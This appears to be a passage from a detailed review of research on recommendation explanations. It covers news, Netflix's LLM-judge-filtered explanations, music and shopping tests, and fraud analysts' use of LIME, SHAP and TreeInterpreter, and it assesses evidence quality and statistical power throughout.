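LISTEN took about 30 seconds per article on an ordinary laptop, too slow for a service that needs millions of reasons. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to imitate it in about a millisecond. On new data, the network matched LISTEN with 98.7% accuracy. The evidence that LISTEN itself is faithful comes from small artificial rankings like the one above. The reasons Blendle showed were faithful but incomplete. They included only the features that had moved an article up, since a line such as "because you do not really like X" would confuse readers.

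For 14 days, half of the users with a personalised selection could see the old reasons and half could see the new ones.

| | Rules of thumb | Faithful reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons seen per user, among users who saw any | 1.83 | 1.72 |
| Views followed by opening an article within two minutes | 12.1% | 11.6% |
| Views within twenty minutes after opening an article | 11.0% | 10.7% |

None of these differences was significant, and neither was the difference in the number of articles people read. The researchers had hoped to explain the ranking without changing what people read, so they concluded that the faithful reasons were safe to use. The test supports that conclusion only weakly, because so few people looked at the reasons that even bad ones might have done no visible harm.

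The result also shows a limit of live tests. A service that judged its explanations only by how much people read would have no reason to choose the faithful ones over the made-up ones.

### Rewriting the headline

An explanation is harder to miss if it is part of the headline. Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives*, tried this with readers of POPROX, a research newsletter that sends people in the United States a daily selection of Associated Press stories. The researchers wanted people to read a more balanced mix of domestic and world news. For five weeks in 2025, they randomly divided 120 readers into three groups of 40:

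- **Topics only.** The mix of topics in each newsletter matched the topics the reader had clicked on before.
- **Balanced.** The newsletter also matched the Associated Press's own mix of domestic and world news that day.
- **Balanced with new previews.** In addition, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote the headlines and summary lines of the stories that the balancing had added.

If an added story was similar enough to one the reader had clicked on, the model linked the two. For example, a reader who had followed Google's appeal against a European fine would see a story about its American court case under the headline "Google faces Justice Department search trial after EU Android antitrust setback". If no earlier story was similar enough, the model related the added story to one of the reader's three favourite topics. For someone interested in technology, a story about bright auroras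 on Jupiter became one about "technological advancements in space imaging".

Sun and colleagues describe these previews as a way of putting explanations of relevance into the headline. Unlike a separate "because you read" line, which readers can ignore or disagree with, a new headline changes the journalist's description of the story, and readers may not notice that it has been tailored to them. The previews were also not faithful as explanations. They suggested a link with the reader's interests, but the model rewrote only stories that had been included to improve the newsletter's balance of domestic and world news.

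#### Offline results and field results

Before the experiment, the researchers used four weeks of readers' clicks to decide how strongly to balance the newsletter. They trained the recommender on the first three weeks and tried 60 settings on the fourth. They scored each setting on how high it ranked the stories people had clicked and how closely it matched the target mix of topics and places.

The chosen setting worked as intended in the field. The gap between the newsletter's mix of domestic and world news and the Associated Press's own mix was about 97% smaller in the balanced group than in the topics-only group. For the stories people clicked on, the gap was about 93% smaller. The offline and field results agree, but this was an easy test because the algorithm chooses the newsletter's stories and people can only click on those.

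The offline score was less helpful for the previews. The model linked two stories only if their similarity passed a threshold, on a scale where identical stories score 1. The researchers first chose a threshold of 0.3 by comparing the new previews with the originals using ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score. Pilot users then complained about some of the previews, including one that linked the death of Virginia Giuffre to a change of leadership at 7-Eleven, presenting both as stories of "determination". Raising the threshold to 0.4 excluded the previews they had found inappropriate.

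ROUGE-L doesn't distinguish a tasteless comparison from a helpful one, and it penalises any preview that adds context from another story, even though adding that context was the purpose of the rewriting. Sun and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and used the score only as a starting point.

In the field, the new previews had no significant effect on clicks overall. The result varied with the type of preview:

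| Preview | Share of stories | Odds of a click, compared with no rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a story the reader had clicked on | 10% | 42% higher |
| Linked to a favourite topic | 32% | No significant difference |
| Not rewritten | 58% | – |

The odds are the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click. People clicked on about 4% of stories that had not been rewritten, so odds 42% higher mean a chance of about 5.6%. Since only a tenth of the stories had such previews, the total number of clicks would rise by only about 4%. The effect in the Blendle test was also diluted, but there it was because few readers saw the treatment.

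The 42% may not be due to the previews at all. The model could write this type of preview only when a story closely resembled one the reader had already chosen. Someone who has clicked on one story about Google and competition law is more likely to click on the next one, whatever its headline. The researchers adjusted for each reader's interest in 14 broad topics, such as business or technology, but not for interest in a particular running story. They could have checked this by finding equivalent stories in the balanced group, where readers saw the original headlines, but they analyzed only the group with new previews.

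The lack of an overall effect is just as uncertain. The analysis includes only the 67 of 120 readers who clicked on anything during the five weeks. The odds of a click were 1.5 times as high in the balanced group as in the topics-only group, but even that difference was not significant. In *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials*, Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues (2026) used simulated readers based on past clicks to estimate how many POPROX readers such experiments need. They measured whether a reader clicks on at least one story in a newsletter. Detecting a 1.5-fold rise in those odds takes 300 to 400 readers per group, and a 1.3-fold rise takes 750 to 800. With 40 per group, an experiment could easily miss an improvement large enough to matter to a newspaper.

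### Persuading people to read what they avoid

An explanation might matter more for stories that people would normally skip. *Explanations for Recommended Low-Interest News Articles Fail to Persuade Selective News Avoiders* (Forstner, Starke and Trattner, May 2026) tested this in two studies, with 150 and then 200 American adults recruited online. Participants named their favourite and least favourite kinds of news, such as politics, crime or sports. They then saw an article with two recommendations, one from each category, and chose which to read. Each person made this choice twice.

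The story from the least favourite category usually had a label that addressed a common reason for avoiding news. The researchers had first asked 25 other people to rate several wordings, and they used the best one for each reason:

| Reason for avoiding news | Label (paraphrased) | How likely people thought they were to choose the story, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Fact-checked for accuracy | 4.04 |
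| Negativity | Focuses on solutions | 3.68 |
| Too much information | Keeps to the key points | 3.64 |
| Irrelevance | Recommended by 82% of readers of your age in your region | 3.44 |
| None (for comparison) | Trending now | 3.40 |

These labels are closer to advertising than to the reasons Blendle gave. They give people a reason to read the story, but don't explain why the system chose it. The software assigned them at random, so a story could get the "solutions" label whether or not it discussed any solutions.

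People chose the story from their least favourite category 22.3% of the time in the first study and 28.8% in the second. No label made a significant difference compared with the line "You might also like this article" in the first study or with no label in the second. The label about readers of the same age had the highest rate in both studies, at 28.6% and 34.4%, although people in the pilot had expected it to influence them less than most of the others. That ranking could be due to chance. If the six conditions in the second study were equal in size, each had about 67 choices, so a difference would have to be about 15 percentage points to be significant.

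Participants nevertheless rated the labels as easy to understand (about 3.9 out of 5) and fairly useful (3.5 in the first study and 3.7 in the second). As in the laboratory studies of placebic explanations, high ratings did not reliably indicate that an explanation had any effect.

Forstner and colleagues put more weight on attention, suggesting that labels work when people notice them. In the first study, people who gave the label the lowest rating for grabbing their attention had a 5% chance of choosing the story, compared with about 50% for those who gave it the highest. But participants gave these ratings after choosing. Someone who had just picked a story would naturally remember its label better, or mention it to justify the choice. To find out which came first, researchers would have to make the label more prominent for a random half of participants.

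The task also made it unusually hard for an explanation to change someone's choice, because the alternative was always a story from their favourite category. A label might have more influence when both stories are of moderate interest. About three-quarters of participants looked at online news every day, so most were not avoiding news in general.

### What news organisations use

Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product managers at nine news organisations, including the BBC, the *Los Angeles Times* and *Der Spiegel*. Seven of the nine personalise some of what readers see. None reported using explainability algorithms for readers or staff. One interviewee thought the engineers on the team might be using such tools for debugging.

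Some interviewees doubted that readers want explanations. One engineer recalled that only one person had asked about the recommender in its first year, a student interested in the subject. Another interviewee's team discusses explanations about twice a year but has never been convinced that they would help more than a small group of users or set the service apart from its competitors. Others worried that explanations would clutter the page or draw complaints from readers who had been content until they learned how the list was made.

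The low number of enquiries is weak evidence of low interest, because few people write to a newspaper about its software, and readers can't easily ask about personalisation they haven't noticed. But the interviews do show that, however interested readers are, engineers don't feel they have to meet a demand for explanations. Engineers who were open to explanations said that other work came first, such as improving the recommender or replacing old data systems.

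One interviewee also objected on editorial grounds, comparing explanations to the settings that news sites once offered for choosing topics. According to this interviewee, every site had tried these settings and dropped them because they made it harder for editors to promote stories they considered important. Editors influence recommendations at most of these organisations, often through fixed rules. At one, recommenders remove political programmes from suggestions based on what a user liked. A line such as "because you watched" would only partly explain such a list.

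Three organisations had instead built dashboards that show editors what the recommender is doing. Editors can use these to spot problems that click counts would miss. At one organisation, the recommender had paired a report of arson attacks at a New York synagogue with an article about Holocaust Memorial Day, apparently because both concerned Jewish people, and editors objected. Kareem and colleagues recommend starting with such internal tools because the benefits of explanations for readers are uncertain. They recruited their sample through their own contacts and referrals, mostly in Europe and North America, so it doesn't show how common these practices are worldwide.

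A few organisations may still add explanations for readers. An interviewee at one said a "because you read" module could be the next project. Another organisation already shows general reasons based on the reader's area, but has not tested more personal ones.

### The case for transparency

All of this evidence is about whether explanations get people to read more, or at least not less. Supporters of explanations often argue instead that people are entitled to know how a service selects their news, because the selection shapes what they know about public affairs. On this view, a newspaper should explain its choices even if no one reads more as a result, much as it prints corrections that few readers look for.

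The Blendle data hint that some readers use explanations for understanding. In the 2018 test, about 11% of views of reasons came in the twenty minutes after the reader opened an article, nearly as many as in the two minutes before. Someone who looks up the reason after opening the article isn't using it to decide whether to open it. They may be wondering why Blendle picked the article for them, and the open rate doesn't measure whether they got a satisfactory answer.

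Sullivan, Bountouridis and colleagues (2019), in *Reading News with a Purpose*, give a fuller account of what readers might gain. They propose explaining the profile that the system has built of the reader, in three steps:

1. **Transparency.** Readers see the data the service holds on them, such as how much they read about each topic in a month.
2. **Context.** They see how their reading compares with that of other people or with everything the newspaper published.
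3. **Self-actualisation.** They choose a goal, such as broadening their horizons, and the system recommends topics that would help them reach it.

The second step is risky because people who see the average may drift towards it. The researchers tested part of the third step with 58 American online workers, using reading data from the Dutch financial newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. Each participant picked the closest match to their own interests from four real readers' profiles. They then saw a map of the topics that reader did and did not read about, and chose three topics to explore next. People chose less familiar topics when the stated goal was to "discover the unexplored" than when it was to broaden their horizons.

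The difference in familiarity was statistically significant but tiny, and the study measured what people said they would read rather than what they actually read. Everyone saw the map, so the experiment tested the effect of the goals, not of the explanation.

*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* comes closer to measuring understanding. The study compared an ordinary political news interface with one that showed people the interests and political leanings the system had inferred from their behaviour, and let them change these. The second interface helped people realise they were in a filter bubble, in which the system mostly showed them news that fitted their existing views. Most then ended up with less extreme news, but some moved to more extreme news, and many who moved to the centre saw a narrower range of political views as a result. Because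 the interface combined an explanation with new controls, we can't tell how much each contributed.

Better understanding might even reduce the metrics that services track. *More Than Justifications* analysed 586 written answers about what people need to know to trust news recommendations, and whether they want to be able to turn personalisation off. Most respondents thought it important to know the news items' sources, which a "because you read" line doesn't mention. More than half were inclined to turn personalisation off, most commonly because they worried about bias or filter bubbles, or preferred the same general news as everyone else. If a clear explanation led such a reader to turn it off, an A/B test might count this as a failure, even though the reader had understood the explanation and acted on it.

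Hardly anyone has tested the argument from transparency on a live service. Tintarev, Knijnenburg and Willemsen (2024), in *Measuring the benefit of increased transparency and control in news recommendation*, support explanations as a way for people to understand their own reading and set goals for it, but they find that the field has done too little testing in live systems to measure the true effects. Such a test would need different measures, such as whether readers can correctly describe what the service has inferred about them, and whether they correct those inferences when they are wrong. It would also need faithful explanations, because made-up reasons like those in Blendle's first test can leave the open rate unharmed and still give readers a false idea of how the service chose their news.

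## What do live tests on large recommendation services show?

Netflix ran a far larger live test than Blendle's and found that explanations changed what people watched, but only by a fraction of a percent. The study is also one of the few in which researchers graded explanations on a benchmark and then tested them on users. Kong and colleagues built an LLM judge to filter the explanations, then compared members who saw those that passed with members who saw none. Music and shopping services have reported larger gains, but their tests are harder to interpret.

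### How Netflix built its judge

Netflix's explanations link a recommended title to one the member already knows. One, for example, describes a film as a heartfelt holiday romance like *My Secret Santa*. A language model writes explanations for each title, in styles meant for different groups of members, and another model picks the one that best fits each member. During the test, the system wrote hundreds of thousands of different explanations a week, far too many for people to check.

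The LLM judge checks them instead. To build it, Netflix had its writing experts set the criteria and human raters label about 900 explanations as pass or fail, with a written reason for each failure. Netflix keeps the details of the criteria confidential, but Kong and colleagues say that every explanation must be accurate, specific to the title, and free of sensitive or offensive content.

Of the 900 explanations, experts wrote some to illustrate particular faults, a language model wrote others that were borderline between pass and fail, and the rest came from an early version of the live system. About 54% were failures, a much higher share than the system normally produces, because the researchers wanted plenty of failures to train and test the judge. As a result, the judge's scores on this benchmark don't show how many faulty explanations reach members.

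Each compulsory criterion has its own judge and written rubric, and the judge gives a reason for every verdict. Kong and colleagues measure how well it agrees with the raters in three ways. Here, "bad" explanations are those the raters failed, and "good" ones are those they passed:

- Specificity = bad explanations the judge rejects ÷ all bad explanations
- Recall = good explanations the judge passes ÷ all good explanations
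- Agreement on reasons = bad explanations the judge rejects for the same reason as the rater ÷ all bad explanations

They combine these into one score:

score = 3 × specificity + recall + agreement on reasons

Specificity counts three times as much because members see any bad explanation that the judge misses, whereas the system only rewrites or drops a good one that the judge rejects. An invented example with 100 explanations shows the effect of the weights:

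| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Bad explanations rejected, out of 54 | 45 | 48 |
| Good explanations passed, out of 46 | 40 | 34 |
| Bad explanations rejected for the right reason, out of 54 | 36 | 36 |
| **Score (maximum 5)** | **4.04** | **4.07** |

The new rubric scores higher, although it catches three more bad explanations and wrongly rejects six more good ones. This tradeoff would be worse in live use, where bad explanations are rarer. If 100 of every 1,000 explanations were bad, the new rubric would catch about six more of them and wrongly reject about 117 more good ones.

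Kong and colleagues improve the judge by changing its rubric, in a loop:

1. The judge grades the labelled explanations using the current rubric.
2. A second model looks at the explanations that both the judge and the rater rejected, and checks whether they gave the same reason.
3. A third model rewrites the rubric to correct the judge's errors. These include wrong verdicts and right verdicts with the wrong reason.
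4. The loop repeats, and the researchers keep the rubric that scores highest on a separate set of examples.

The judge's reason matters because the system later uses it as an instruction for rewriting the explanation. Suppose a rater rejects an explanation for giving away the ending, and the judge rejects it for naming the wrong genre. The verdicts match, but a model using the judge's reason would correct the genre and still give away the ending.

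The researchers compared this method, which includes reasons, with a loop that corrected only wrong verdicts. On one criterion, including the reasons improved specificity more but lowered recall somewhat. On another, the original rubric was already so good that the two methods did equally well. On the third, the loop without reasons only made the rubric worse, leaving the researchers with roughly the original, while the loop with reasons improved all three measures.

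The model that compares reasons matched human raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs. That figure doesn't apply to the judge, which has the harder task of finding the fault. Both use models from the same family, so they may share some errors.

The judge can check whether the two titles are alike, but not whether the recommender chose one of them because they are alike, so the judge's score doesn't measure faithfulness.

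### Blocking, rewriting and checking

If the judge rejects an explanation, the system sends the judge's reason back to the writing model, which writes another draft. If three retries fail, the system drops the explanation. Over 75% of explanations passed within this limit. Kong and colleagues prefer showing no explanation to showing a bad one, because a bad one could reduce members' trust in the service.

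The retry limit was chosen after a test of 1,000 explanations from four writing models. With the three stronger models, three or four retries gave at least 80% of the improvement that more retries could achieve. Fewer than half of the weakest model's explanations passed, even after 12 retries. Writing and judging the explanations cost a few thousand dollars a week.

Retries also give bad explanations more chances to pass. Suppose the judge catches 83% of bad drafts, as with the old rubric in the example, and the writing model produces four bad drafts in a row. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one draft passes is 1 − 0.83⁴, or about half. The real risk is probably lower, because the judge's feedback should improve later drafts and the judge may treat similar drafts alike. But Kong and colleagues don't report how often raters found faults in explanations that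 passed only after a rewrite.

Raters did check such explanations. Each week, they reviewed about 300, including some that had passed at once, some that had passed after a rewrite and some that the system had dropped. The sample favoured new titles, where the judge was most likely to go wrong. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority verdict counted as correct. Kong and colleagues then scored the judge and each rater against the majority, and set a minimum for the judge on each measure:

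minimum = raters' average score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

For example, if three raters have specificities of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82, their average is 0.86 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the judge needs a specificity of at least 0.78. If the raters score 0.96, 0.86 and 0.76, the average is the same but the minimum falls to 0.66. This rule keeps the judge from failing in a week when the explanations are hard for people too, but it also lets a weaker judge pass when the raters disagree.

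The judge stayed above the minimum on every measure throughout the test, but the raters found faults that these scores did not show. Whether some explanations were acceptable depended on how confidently they made a claim. Some compared two stand-up specials that shared superficial tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every required criterion but were still confusing or oddly framed.

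Agreement scores can miss such faults because the judge and the raters work from the same guidelines. If the guidelines don't cover odd framing, both will pass an oddly framed explanation, and their agreement will look perfect. When raters kept finding the same kind of fault, Netflix's experts revised the guidelines and used them to retrain the judge.

### What Netflix members did

For five weeks, Netflix showed explanations to some users of its mobile app and none to others. Tens of millions of members took part. With explanations, viewing shifted by 0.2% towards titles that members had not watched before, and the number of sessions that ended in a successful play rose by 0.3%. Both results were statistically significant (p < 0.05).

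Both figures are relative. If 60% of sessions without explanations ended in a play, a 0.3% rise would bring the share to 60.18%, which is 18 more sessions in every 10,000. Blendle's test was far too imprecise to detect such a small change. Kong and colleagues consider changes of this size meaningful for a single feature at Netflix's scale.

The true effects could be even smaller. Kong and colleagues don't give margins of error, and a result that only just reaches p < 0.05 is compatible with anything from almost no effect to about twice the reported one. They also reported only the measures they thought most relevant to discovering new titles, so we don't know whether total viewing changed or whether members finished what they started.

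No member complained to Netflix about the quality of an explanation during the test. The lack of complaints suggests that seriously offensive text wasn't a problem, but it's weak evidence that the explanations were accurate, since members who never watched the recommended film couldn't tell whether the comparison was fair.

### Did the judge make a difference?

Kong and colleagues call good benchmark results "*necessary*" for explanations to benefit users, "but not *sufficient*". Their live test supports "not *sufficient*" better than "*necessary*". The test was worth running because a judge can confirm that explanations meet Netflix's standards without showing that they help anyone. The results suggest that filtered explanations had some effect on members, but not that the filtering was necessary for that effect.

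To find that out, Netflix would have needed a third group that saw unfiltered explanations. If sessions ending in a play had also risen by 0.3% in that group, the judge would have added nothing to this measure, though it might still have kept embarrassing text off the screen. Plays might even have risen more without the filter, since a misleading explanation can make a film sound better than it is.

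The test also can't show whether explanations with higher judge scores help members more, because members saw only explanations that had passed the judge. Netflix may have been reluctant to show members rejected explanations, but it could have randomly assigned them to explanations filtered with a looser or a stricter rubric, both strict enough for live use, and checked whether the stricter one helped more.

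The judge was also only one part of the system. The writing model, the style of the explanations, the model that matched them to members and the added description of the film could all have contributed to the result. Members can learn from the *My Secret Santa* example that the film is a holiday romance, as well as what it resembles, and the description alone might have encouraged some people to press play.

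### Live tests in music and shopping

Researchers at other services have reported live tests of similar text. *Music Playlist Captioning at Scale with Large Language Models* (Delcluze, Briand and colleagues, 2026) describes captions that a language model writes for personalised playlists on Deezer, a music streaming service. *CARTS* (2025) presents a group of language-model agents that write titles for sets of recommended products on a shopping site. *Enabling Explainable Recommendation in E-commerce with LLM-powered Product Knowledge Graph* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of short reasons for recommending trainers on eBay.

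| Test | What changed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues (Netflix) | Explanations added | Sessions ending in a play +0.3% |
| Delcluze and colleagues (Deezer) | Captions on the same playlists | Significantly higher engagement |
| *CARTS* (shopping site) | New titles in place of an existing model's explanations | Click-through rate +0.8%, add-to-cart rate +6.28% |
| Wang and colleagues (eBay) | Both the products and the text | Clicks +5.19%, purchases within seven days +7.55% |

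The Deezer test most resembles Netflix's because the captions described playlists that were otherwise unchanged. The captions tell listeners more about what is in a playlist than about why the system chose it, but they help people decide whether to listen. Deezer now uses them in a feature with millions of users.

The *CARTS* test compared two kinds of explanation. This comes closer to what is missing from the Netflix test, especially since *CARTS* also used an LLM judge to score titles offline. But it compared only one new system with one old one, which gives a single data point on whether better-scoring explanations help more. It also had no group without explanations, so it doesn't measure the effect of showing them.

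In the eBay test, the effect of the explanations can't be separated from the effect of the suggested products. Wang and colleagues used a language model to suggest products related to a pair of trainers and to give a reason of up to five words for each. A language model then checked the reasons and found 27.86% of them imprecise. The researchers removed weak suggestions, corrected faulty reasons, and showed the results to shoppers who had just added a pair of trainers to their watchlist.

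These shoppers saw rows of products with headings such as "Same Product" or "Same Brand". The other group saw products from eBay's existing recommender, under category names such as "Men's Athletic Shoes" that didn't always match the products below. A "Same Product" row could include the trainers a shopper had just saved, offered by other sellers, which could easily raise sales even without a heading. Wang and colleagues credit both the better product choices and the explanations, but their test can't show how much each contributed.

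Spotify's audiobook shelves pose the same difficulty. *Contextualizing Spotify's Audiobook List Recommendations with Descriptive Shelves* (2025) describes a system that groups books by each listener's interests, under headings such as "Uplifting Women's Fiction". The heading explains why the books are there, but the grouping also determines which books the listener sees.

The largest claimed effect comes from Spotify's work with Llama, Meta's family of language models. According to Meta's *How Spotify is using Llama to create personalized recommendations* (2024), people were four times more likely to engage with a creator's content when they saw why Spotify had recommended it. Meta doesn't describe the comparison or say how many people it involved. A summary of the project by ZenML, which keeps a database of language-model deployments, gives the increase as "up to" four times, which suggests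 a best case rather than an average.

An explanation can also have a large effect on one recommendation but a tiny effect on the whole service. If it makes someone choose an unfamiliar film over a familiar one, plays of the unfamiliar film go up, but the session would have ended in a play anyway. Netflix's figure counts only the extra sessions in which someone found something to watch, so we should expect it to be much smaller than a figure for individual titles.

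### What people say they would watch

Asking people whether an explanation makes them want to watch a film is much cheaper than a live test. Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026) asked 759 people in the United States for *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*. Participants marked which of ten popular films they had seen, and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, recommended other films. One group received no explanations, another received generic ones about the recommended film, and a third received tailored ones that linked it to films they had seen. Explanations could be up to 100 words long.

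| Average rating out of 7 | No explanation | Generic | Tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to watch the film | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |
| Transparency, trust and scrutability | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Persuasiveness and satisfaction | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Effectiveness, efficiency and helpfulness | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |

Tailored explanations made people more willing to watch a film than no explanation did, and generic ones made them less willing, though the second result is less certain. Most participants rated several films, and one person's ratings tend to be similar. In an analysis that allowed for this, tailored explanations still scored significantly higher than no explanation (by 0.28 points), but generic ones no longer scored significantly lower.

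The two kinds of explanation also differed in tone. The generic text for *Interstellar* compared the film to a burrito full of science fiction, while the tailored one compared it to *Inception*, *Gladiator* and *Mad Max: Fury Road*. If jokes like the burrito one were common in the generic explanations, they may have put people off, so tailoring may not entirely explain why the tailored ones did better.

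It's also unclear what people were rating. Those who saw no explanation still gave an average rating of 4.94 to a group of statements, including one about whether the text helped them understand the basis for the recommendation. Feng and colleagues interviewed 30 participants and found that many had judged the film and the explanation together, despite instructions to judge only the explanation.

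The study did not measure whether participants later watched the films. The rise in willingness from 4.61 to 4.85 is about 5%, but a point on a rating scale doesn't correspond to any particular number of plays. Participants also had to consider and rate each recommendation, whereas Netflix members could scroll past an explanation without reading it. People can also be poor at predicting their own choices, as with the labels that Forstner and colleagues tested on news stories.

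The two results are therefore compatible. An explanation could make a film noticeably more appealing to people who stop to read it and still barely change how much people watch across millions of sessions. The film study suggests that explanations linking a film to a person's viewing history are worth testing, but it can't predict how much more people will watch.

### Better choices or more persuasion?

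Netflix's results don't show whether members made better choices. Kong and colleagues interpret the extra plays as a sign that members found something to watch more easily, and the shift to unfamiliar titles as a sign of discovery. Both interpretations may be right, but persuasive explanations that led people to films they didn't enjoy would also increase plays of unfamiliar titles, at least for a while. Judged by plays alone, the flattering review quotes in the experiment by Balog and colleagues would also have looked like a success.

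Wording can change choices even when the information stays the same. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) had 529 people choose an instant coffee or a hotel from recommendations that matched their stated preferences. Some explanations mentioned only those preferences. Others added sustainability facts, which a language model presented plainly, framed to be more persuasive, or combined with a statement about what other people choose.

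The plain facts left choices essentially unchanged, although people rated the explanations more highly. Framing the facts raised the share of sustainable choices to 69%, and mentioning other people's choices raised it to 67%. The researchers wanted to promote sustainable products, but a company could use the same techniques to promote the products that earn it the most. In either case, a change in people's choices doesn't show that they understood their options better.

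In *Explore, Exploit, and Explain*, McInerney, Lacker and colleagues at Spotify (2018) used a bandit algorithm to choose both the recommendations and the explanations on Spotify's home page. The algorithm learned from whether people streamed what it showed them. In a talk about the work, they listed among its limitations that streaming might not reflect how satisfied people were.

Streaming services could get closer to an answer by checking whether members finish the titles they start and how they rate them afterwards. They could also ask a small random sample of members to rate a film after reading its explanation and again after watching it, much as Tintarev and Masthoff did with cameras. By that measure, an explanation can be good even if it puts people off a film. One man in the film study said that the recommended films didn't interest him, but that he had understood they weren't for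 him. The explanations may have kept him from watching films he wouldn't have enjoyed, a benefit that play counts don't measure.

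## Do explanations improve the decisions of professionals at work?

Many decisions at work can later be judged right or wrong, so researchers can check whether explanations improved them. The main tests had mixed results. Lists of reasons didn't help analysts who review card payments for fraud, while heat maps helped factory inspectors a lot and radiologists somewhat less. At a fashion company, staff did better with an algorithm they couldn't understand than with one they could, though the two algorithms also differed in other ways.

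### Three ways to explain a fraud score

The two fraud studies used the same large online retailer. A model scores each payment's risk of fraud from 0 to 1,000. The retailer's system automatically approves payments that score below 500 and declines those above 617. Human analysts review the ones in between, using details such as the delivery address, the device and the card's history.

The model is a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. Each tree asks a series of questions about the payment and ends in a score. The researchers tested three methods of picking out the details that did most to raise or lower the score:

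- **LIME** makes thousands of altered copies of a payment, records how the model scores them, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the model for similar payments. The weights show how much each detail matters.
- **SHAP** borrows a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players. It works out how much the expected score changes as each detail becomes known, and averages this over every order in which the details could become known.
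- **TreeInterpreter** follows the payment through each tree. At every question, it credits the detail in question with the change in the average score.

An invented decision tree shows how SHAP and TreeInterpreter can differ. The tree splits payments by whether the customer is new and then, for new customers, by whether the billing and delivery addresses differ. The average score is 200 for all payments, 300 for new customers, and 600 for new customers with different addresses. For a payment in that last group, TreeInterpreter attributes 100 points to the customer being new and 300 to the addresses. SHAP also considers the opposite order. If the expected score is 300 when it is known only that the addresses differ, the addresses add 100 points and being new adds 300. SHAP averages the two orders and attributes 200 points to each factor. Both methods account for the whole rise from 200 to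 600, but only TreeInterpreter makes the addresses the main reason.

### The first fraud study

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional fraud analysts review past payments that the retailer already knew to be honest or fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation as well. Each explanation listed six details, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. The analysts reviewed 200 payments in each of the first two stages and 300 with each explanation method. Half the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

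| What analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Honest payments blocked | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.5% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

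The model's score made analysts faster but left their accuracy barely better than chance. Adding explanations seemed to recover 5 to 9 points of accuracy, though analysts were still most accurate without any help from the model. Jesus and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the score alone and any of the three explanation methods. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who later reran the study, mistakenly describe the gain from explanations as statistically significant.

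The analysts also went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. When analysts reviewed the same payments with the score alone, they agreed no more often than they would by chance (a kappa of −0.02, compared with 0.41 with the data alone). The first figure is based on only about 25 payments, so it may be a fluke.

SHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME often gave different reasons for the same score. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of the six details in their explanations, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME also gave the same detail in 89.7% of its explanations. Analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide quickly.

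### The second fraud study

Amarasinghe and colleagues brought back the same three analysts, the only ones available for this work, and made the test more like their real job.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the real rate among reviewed payments |
| Main outcome | Correct decisions | Revenue lost through wrong decisions |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
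| Conditions | Data, score, three explanation methods | The same, plus random and irrelevant explanations |
| Payments per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | Only about explanations | The same in every condition |
| Interviews afterwards | None | All three analysts |

The new outcome measure reflects the fact that some mistakes cost the retailer more than others:

revenue lost = cost of wrong decisions ÷ revenue if every decision were right

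The researchers estimated the costs from the retailer's data and conversations with the analysts. They assumed that an honest customer's later purchases are worth three times the current payment, so approving an honest $100 payment is worth $400. Blocking it costs $80 on average, because the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases. Approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs $300.

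Suppose analysts review 100 payments of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. Each missed fraud loses $300 and each blocked honest payment loses $80, so missing 8 frauds and blocking 10 honest payments loses 8 × $300 + 10 × $80 = $3,200. That is 9.4% of the 85 × $400 = $34,000 that perfect decisions would have brought in. An analyst who approved everything would lose 13.2% but would be right 85% of the time, more often than analysts in any condition of the second study. Plain accuracy can therefore be misleading when fraud is rare.

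| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| Data, score and random details | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
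| Data, score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

No explanation method significantly changed the revenue lost or the accuracy of decisions compared with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues recalculated the losses under many other assumptions about costs and again found no significant differences. SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts, by about 16 and 14 seconds per payment respectively.

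These times include a ten-minute penalty for each payment an analyst referred to a senior colleague, which the researchers counted as a correct decision. With the score, analysts referred 2.2% of payments instead of 5.9%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The penalty accounts for only about 6 of the 16 seconds that SHAP explanations added.

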